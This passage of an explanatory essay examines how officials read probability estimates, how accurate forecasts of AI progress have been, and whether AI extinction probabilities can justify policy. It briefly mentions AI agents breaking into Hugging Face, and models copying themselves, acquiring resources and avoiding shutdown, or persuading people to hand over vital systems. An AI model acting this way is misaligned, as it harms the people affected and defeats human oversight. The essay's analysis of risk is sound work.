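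Part of this gap may come from the phrases themselves. "Remote" covered 0% to 14%, so an official using words could not express 99% certainty that something was false. When the researchers scored the answers on the official American scale, which has narrower bands at the ends, the gap shrank to 8%. The more accurate half of the officials did about equally well with either format. Training might remove much of the rest. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved judgements in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

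Psychologists have also found that most people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen called this the "preference paradox" in 1990. Speakers probably prefer words because they take less effort, are harder to prove wrong, and don't require a fully worked-out opinion. Listeners who have to act on the opinion would rather have it stated precisely.

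This preference gives words an advantage in government, because analysts choose the format of the papers that ministers read. Most of the officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed about crowd forecasting preferred percentages, but analysts seldom supplied them. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print words and numbers together, as in "Likely (65%–75%)", partly because readers differ in which they prefer. This helps readers more than analysts, because an analyst who dislikes numbers would still have to choose one.

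### How officials learn from uncertain evidence

A forecast can change a decision only if officials revise their beliefs when they see it. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville studied 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as free school meals, would raise school enrolment. They then saw the results of hypothetical studies and estimated again.

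Suppose an official expects a gain of two percentage points and the new results average four. If she moves her estimate to three, she has given the new results a weight of one half. In general,

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate),

where *k* is the weight. A perfectly consistent reasoner would choose *k* by comparing how precise the new result is with how sure she was before, and wouldn't care whether the news was good. Participants gave good news more weight than bad, by about 0.17 in one of the main analyses. (A stricter analysis, which left out people whose answers implied odd weights, put the difference at 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance.) They also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, although the evidence for this was weaker.

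In a simulation based on these biases, someone who has read six typical studies expects a gain of 4.5 points, whereas consistent reasoning would give 4.1. Her 95% range is also about a third narrower than it should be. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but the two groups' biases in learning did not differ significantly.

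Participants handled uncertainty better when real money was at stake. The researchers asked 308 of them to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide ranges around the results for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research, which is roughly how a sensible official should respond. Officials may therefore handle probabilities better when they make decisions than when they answer surveys about their beliefs, just as people can use rain forecasts without being able to define them.

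Officials also seem keen to learn about programmes they could run. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) found that mayors and other municipal officials in Brazil were willing to pay to see the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

To test how people respond to p(doom), researchers could simply show some people the statement that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, show others the same warning without the number, and compare the two groups' beliefs and support for regulation. No results from such an experiment seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest studies tested other parts of the message.

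*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median was about 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%. The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend an event about extinction aren't typical. The audience also heard a talk and a discussion, so the study can't show how they would have responded to a probability alone.

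*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that short readings about AI risk did not significantly change AI experts' beliefs.

Other studies compared how people respond to different AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups held in July and August, recommends starting with present harms, moving on to recent incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, and only then raising future catastrophes. Focus groups are a poor way to measure the size of an effect, but both studies suggest that extinction is a bad place to start. Both came before Jacob Coxon's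 resignation put extinction in the news, so the public may now react differently.

It is also unclear how much greater concern would change people's views on policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as risky much more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. They differed less from other people on how and at what level to regulate. The researchers measured existing concern without trying to change it, so the result can't show that a higher published probability would increase support for safety rules.

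How a published forecast affects readers probably depends on what they already believed. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%. A forecast of 10% could alarm someone who had guessed 1% and reassure someone who had guessed 30%. An experiment that reported only the average change might show almost no effect, even if the forecast had influenced most readers.

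### From icy roads to extinction

The experiments give only limited support to the idea that institutions neglect forecasts because readers misunderstand numbers. Many readers do misjudge what a 30% chance of rain refers to, and Westwood and colleagues found that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning expected a landslide. But replacing a percentage with "unlikely" usually makes the confusion worse. The results fit better with the view that experts underestimate their readers, since numerical ranges barely reduced trust and percentages made some officials more cautious. To fully test whether misunderstanding explains the neglect, researchers would have to give an institution clearer numbers and see whether it used forecasts more often.

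The evidence is thinnest for small probabilities. The climate panel's readers overestimated the probability meant by "very unlikely" even when they were shown the number, and the lowest chance in the hostage scenario was 35%. We can't tell from either experiment whether an official would treat a 0.1% chance of catastrophe differently from a 1% chance, although that tenfold difference could determine whether a safeguard is worth buying.

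Readers may also disagree about what the event is. One of the climate sentences described a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current as very unlikely. Budescu and colleagues point out that people could understand the probability perfectly and still disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. Forecasts of "doom" have the same problem, and stating the probability as a percentage does not solve it.

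Readers also have no experience of extinction, so they have to compare a stated probability of it with something familiar. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a drug or a nuclear reactor. A reader who thinks instead of a one-in-ten chance of rain might not be concerned.

Disagreement among experts is another difficulty. Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025), in *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, gave households in the United States and Germany professional inflation forecasts that seemed more or less precise. People were more likely to revise their own expectations when the forecast seemed precise, but those who revised them did so by about the same amount either way. If readers treat AI forecasts similarly, a panel could candidly publish its members' estimates as a range from 1% to 50%, and many readers might ignore it and keep their existing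 opinion.

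## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI systems would soon do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. Nobody can score their estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is in the same way, because none has happened and most of the deadlines are decades away.

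### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some of the 172 questions covered the next two years, and others ran to 2100. Because the longest-range forecasts can't be checked for decades, the institute also tried rewarding people for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

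The table gives median answers, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts in the last row are AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

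The rows are easy to mix up. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, gave 6% and 1% as the figures for AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. The format may have been part of the reason. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and having forgotten the details by then.

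The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% is therefore the median among people interested enough to sign up and stay.

How the institute asked for the number may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction about a millionfold. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect tournament participants less, because many experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold reduction would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%.

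### Gold medals and green hydrogen

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the first 38 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the participants gave low probabilities to what AI systems later did.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
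| Their score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

For the gold medal alone, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, while someone who answered 50% would have scored 0.25. An exam board that planned to redesign its take-home papers if the chance of AI reaching this level was above 5% would have started on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they don't count as four separate misses.

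Across all resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may have been better on AI partly because they were optimistic about their own field, rather than because they understood it better.

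Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the recent trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still didn't beat continuing the recent trend, which an official could have done without access to experts.

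### Eighteen months of AI progress

The errors continued after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which regularly answers questions about AI. The table shows some of his comparisons.

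| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, the hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
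| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both test scores were higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve problems such as the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that AI "seems to have solved" it, although formal validation could take several years. He had forecast a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

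The vaguer predictions are harder to judge. Todd writes that the numbers in his March 2025 article "weren't formal forecasts", and he counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. His forecasts for the panel are better evidence because they came with ranges. Three of the results were within his ranges or on course to be, and his other two forecasts were far too low.

Todd thinks company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and that they were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they predicted for six months' time happened in six to 18 months. This standard is lenient, since an event that takes 18 months has taken three times as long as predicted. Leaders also often say what AI "will do" without defining it, so whoever checks the claim has to decide what counts. Todd is similarly lenient with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid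 progress. He calls it one of the most accurate forecasts, although events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, according to the group that wrote it.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is also too strong. A survey at the start of 2025 asked people to predict AI scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecast for FrontierMath as 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. These forecasters were predicting less far ahead than Todd's, and they had just seen a new model raise the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

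That jump helps explain why others went wrong. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last or return to the older, slower trend, so he often forecast something in between, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles every few months, a forecaster who adds a couple of points each time will soon be forecasting far too low.

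Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. An older analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated some other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A labour ministry could therefore have relied on the forecasts fairly safely over this period, but an agency using them to prepare for AI-assisted hacking would have started too late.

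### Current estimates of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Three months later the institute launched a dashboard on which AI systems answer a similar question every week. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation.

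AIRO defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The event counts as an AI catastrophe only if AI is the "proximate cause", meaning roughly the immediate one. People could still argue over some cases, such as a virus a terrorist designed with an AI system's help. The AIRO figures below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

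| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Both groups of forecasters expect most of the danger before 2050 to come after 2030. Both are much less worried than Evan Hubinger, who gave a chance above 10% that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The experts gave a chance of about 2% that it would kill at least 10% of people, over a period 14 years longer than his.

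The launch article compares the experts' estimate with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction, although Amodei's number was for things going very badly. Even specialists in writing precise questions can misstate the event when they quote someone else's probability.

AIRO reports the median estimate from four leading models, two made by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Models that learned from much of the same text may share errors. A government might also hesitate to cite risk estimates from products of the companies it is trying to regulate. The institute takes the estimates seriously mainly because AI systems now forecast other events about as well as the best human forecasters.

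### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems drew level with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that overall parity would come in November 2026, so AI forecasting improved slightly faster than predicted. Computer programs generate some of the benchmark's questions from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. According to the institute, 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters in July on early results for the data questions, and one system did so on the market questions for the first time.

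Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says the superforecasters who supplied the 2024 answers worked largely alone and rarely updated them, although they normally do better in teams that keep revising. It also notes that one older model's forecasts almost exactly followed the market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. Both objections are reasonable, even though Good Judgment has a business to protect.

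Copying matters because an official can read a market price without AI. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the prices it saw. Since the superforecasters also failed to do so, the result is at least as much evidence of a flaw in the test as of a flaw in the AI systems.

The forecasting website Metaculus has professionals and bots forecast the same new questions, so it doesn't have to rely on old human answers. Its scores compare a team of top bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

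| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically clear in three of the first four seasons but in neither of the last two. Individual professionals kept an advantage for longer. On questions that resolved by May 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. Wilson found that only four did in the summer season. Adding weaker bots to the team made its score worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which supports AIRO's choice to use only a few leading models.

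Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who has been working with one of the companies that make the bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

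These contests mostly cover events within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast 2050. Both human and AI forecasters also seem to predict AI progress poorly. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar mathematics problems that year. Some of the experts he consulted don't think forecasters have a general problem with AI. A few surprises are normal, but the surprises about AI have mostly been in the same direction.

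Even enthusiasts of forecasting can find it hard to accept an unwelcome forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may well be right, but he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged him. A minister with a favourite policy could reject any unwelcome forecast on the same grounds if the forecaster lacked a long record on similar questions.

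### Whether faster progress means more danger

AI experts came closer than superforecasters on the gold medal and were also more worried about extinction. Their better forecast on the medal is only modest evidence that they are right about extinction. Suppose an official first gives the two groups equal weight, which puts the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 1.7%. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the official treats this as a fair test of the two groups, the experts' weight rises from 50% to 79% and the combined estimate to about 2.4%. Even this increase depends on assuming that whoever is better at predicting mathematics results is also better at predicting extinction.

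The tournament gives little support for that assumption. Participants who did well on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. But the comparison used only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so a weak link between accuracy and worry could have gone unnoticed.

Karger described a follow-up project to find near-term events that might settle the dispute. Its 22 participants were in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments. Yet they expected the answer to even the best question resolving by 2030 to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

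The groups were closer on other questions. Both gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance of an AI disaster within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. A disaster meant extinction, or the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. Faster progress gives the sceptics some reason to expect danger sooner, but they already expected very capable AI this century. They would need evidence that such systems tend to escape control or cause great harm to change their minds much, and an AI winning a mathematics medal isn't evidence of either.

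The sceptics said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They put the chance of such a finding at about 1%.

AIRO's models also forecast greater risk if AI progresses faster. When each model's estimate assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had forecast, the combined probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. On either estimate, a government would buy a safeguard worth buying at any risk above 0.1% and reject a measure that needs a 5% risk.

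Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress, so a government that relies on their dates may start preparing too late. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it had reached 94% by September 2026. Suppose a government needs three years to build a defence against a capability that forecasters expect in 2030. If it trusts the date, it can begin in 2027. If the capability instead arrives in 2026, an error about as large as Todd's, the government should have begun in 2023.

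## Whether AI risk probabilities can justify policy

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction rest on little more than judgement, and critics argue that a government shouldn't base costly rules on AI risk probabilities that nobody can check. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to judge how large the risk is before it can choose between an expensive restriction and doing nothing. For cheap precautions, nearly any estimate leads to the same decision.

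### What a government has to explain

The fullest case against using these numbers comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They begin with legitimacy. Someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody a reason, but a government that restricts people does. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download. The companies and researchers who lose by it could fairly ask where the government's 10% came from. (They don't object to forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies.)

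George W. Bush reasoned this way in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) recounts how Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, briefed him on it. Hayden had almost no doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave that judgement "with low confidence" because his analysts couldn't find the other parts such a programme needs. Bush replied that his policy on pre-emptive strikes required an imminent threat, and decided not to attack. The probability was high, but the evidence was too thin to publicly justify a strike.

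The demand for justification can also count against inaction. People who would die in an AI catastrophe haven't agreed to the risk, and someone who puts that risk at 10% could reasonably reject a policy of letting companies continue developing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Governments usually do the same for new software, but they require the owners of a nuclear power station to show that it is safe before switching it on. Which rule suits AI depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which the probabilities were meant to estimate.

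### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. Car insurers use past cases. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough to set a price. AI extinction has no comparable set of past cases. People have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

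Even a long list of past cases may not help estimate the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes the trend in death tolls from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extends it to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this seriously, because a slight bend in the trend could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

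Asteroid risk is an exception because scientists can use theory to estimate it. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control a system with that much power.

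*AI Survival Stories* (2026), by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and others, is a more direct attempt at a model. It sorts the ways humanity might survive into four. Science may hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. Powerful AI may turn out to have harmless goals, or people may detect and disable the dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail, so the chances of failure can be multiplied. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of failing gets a 6% risk of disaster, while someone who gives each 90% gets 66%.

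Breaking the question up like this helps two people find where they disagree, but each input is still a guess. Leaving out a way to survive makes the risk look too high. Multiplying the probabilities can also make a risk look too low if the steps are related, as titotal illustrates with Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Donald Trump, who went on to win, a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, or about 2% overall. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones.

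The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI persuading people to give it control of vital systems.

Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability is meant to express how likely an outcome is, not how much the forecaster knows. You would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and you would give the same chance to a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction, although you know far less about that coin. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a probability can ask the forecaster.

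Alexander also claims that a person who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it can destroy the world at 50%. This claim is weaker than his main point, because a person who considered three outcomes instead of two (extinction, a smaller catastrophe, or neither) would, by the same reasoning, put extinction at a third. His main point is sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they think these particular ones are too poorly supported for a government to act on.

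### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

A good track record could make up for a missing explanation, since people trust weather forecasters without following their models. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine a perfect forecaster, who always gives an event's true probability, and a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. How many forecasts would the perfect forecaster need for a 95% chance of the better average score?

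Their answer is on the order of a trillion under the Brier score and a hundred million under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes severely, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty.

The Brier figure is easy to check. If an event's true probability is *p*, forecasting 1% instead of *p* worsens the expected score by (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all values of *p* below 1%, that is about 0.000033. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so the average gap across all events is 0.00000033. A single Brier score typically varies by about 0.2 through luck, so two separate averages over *N* forecasts typically differ by about 0.28/√*N* through luck alone. For a 95% chance of the right ranking, the real gap must be about 1.64 times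 that difference, which requires roughly two trillion forecasts. The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives about two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure comes from a footnote that leaves out constant factors.

These numbers are so large largely because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out.

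| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, any probability | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events, any probability | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The table's figures are approximate, but they show that Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". In an even simpler test, if a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, her numbers are probably too high, because a true 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

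Their conclusion about extinction still holds. Nobody has 300 independent cases that resemble an AI takeover, and rejecting an estimate of 1 in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000. A forecaster could collect that many predictions about dam failures or plane crashes, but accuracy on those might not carry over to an AI takeover. They point out that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

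### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They write that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. A few elections would reveal a bias shared by election forecasters, but few events could correct a shared bias about extinction.

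They also blame the scoring rules. They are right that an unsure forecaster does better with a figure towards the top of her range, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises dismissing something that then happens. But this doesn't mean that she is exaggerating. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. She gets the best expected score under both scoring rules by stating the average, 3.4%, which is far above the middle value of 0.1%. The average is also the right figure to use in the cost-loss rule, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability.

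titotal describes another source of inflation, which comes from trying to be modest. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so say 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

The wording of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages, the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. At least one of these answers must be far off, but the experiment doesn't show which. Asking for percentages may lead people to give figures above 1%. The question about odds came with examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, which may lead people to give tiny figures.

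Some biases push estimates down. titotal mentions the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, and the temptation to avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside such reasons for underestimation because they find them less persuasive, and consider them irrelevant while people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. An official who wants to know the size of the risk needs to consider errors in both directions, though ignoring low estimates may be fair in a debate. Forecasters have greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress several times.

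### Refusing to give a number

The simplest defence of probabilities is that a policy position relies on a judgement about risk even when it gives no number. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. They also remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, so the highest risk they would call optimistic is about 0.015%. This isn't a forecast, but someone who had no idea whether the risk was 0.01% or 10% couldn't call restrictions unnecessary. Any uncertainty that undermines the case for a ban therefore also undermines confidence that a ban isn't needed.

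Numbers also expose disagreements that a phrase can hide, like the one on Sherman Kent's board over "serious possibility". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works in practice. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials turn back into vague fears, and they would rather drop the "charade of quantification". Khan's 15% supports their doubt, since she gave it as evidence of her optimism.

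*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends that governments choose policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. Examples include protecting whistleblowers, requiring accident reports, funding research on risks, building early-warning systems and hiring more technical experts into government. The paper calls the general approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks instead of trying to predict them. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns officials against "the false comfort of prediction".

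Most people in the dispute could support that list, but Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends that governments cautiously promote competition and the open release of models, while conceding that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Suppose that open release prevents $1 billion of harm if AI stays controllable and adds $100 billion if it doesn't. Open release would then be worth encouraging only if the chance of uncontrollable AI were below about 1%. Anyone who recommends it is therefore relying on some estimate of that chance, even if they don't state it.

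### The half-seen die

Another response is to replace the single probability with numbers that separate ignorance from chance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and Lohn asks how worried you should be about rolling a star.

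| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence *for* a star? (belief) | One side certainly has one | 1/6, or 17% |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | One of the three visible sides has one | 1/3, or 33% |
| How much is left after the evidence *against* a star? (plausibility) | Two sides certainly don't have one | 4/6, or 67% |

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. If you had seen every side, both would equal the probability.

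Lohn applies this to a group of forecasters who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25%. They might mean that they have all the evidence they need and a quarter of it points to catastrophe, in which case belief and plausibility are both 25%. Or they might have almost no evidence either way, in which case belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. An official would surely want to know which they mean. A sceptic at 0.1% and a worrier at 25% could agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it.

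But his way of getting a probability from these numbers is flawed, because he divides the evidence for the event by all the evidence seen so far and ignores what hasn't been seen. If you had seen only one side of the die and it had a star, the formula would give a 100% chance of rolling a star.

Combining experts' estimates adds to the problem. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on whether the analyst chooses Dempster's or Yager's formula, both of which are standard.

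| What the experts meant by the rest | Formula | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 32% | 100% |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
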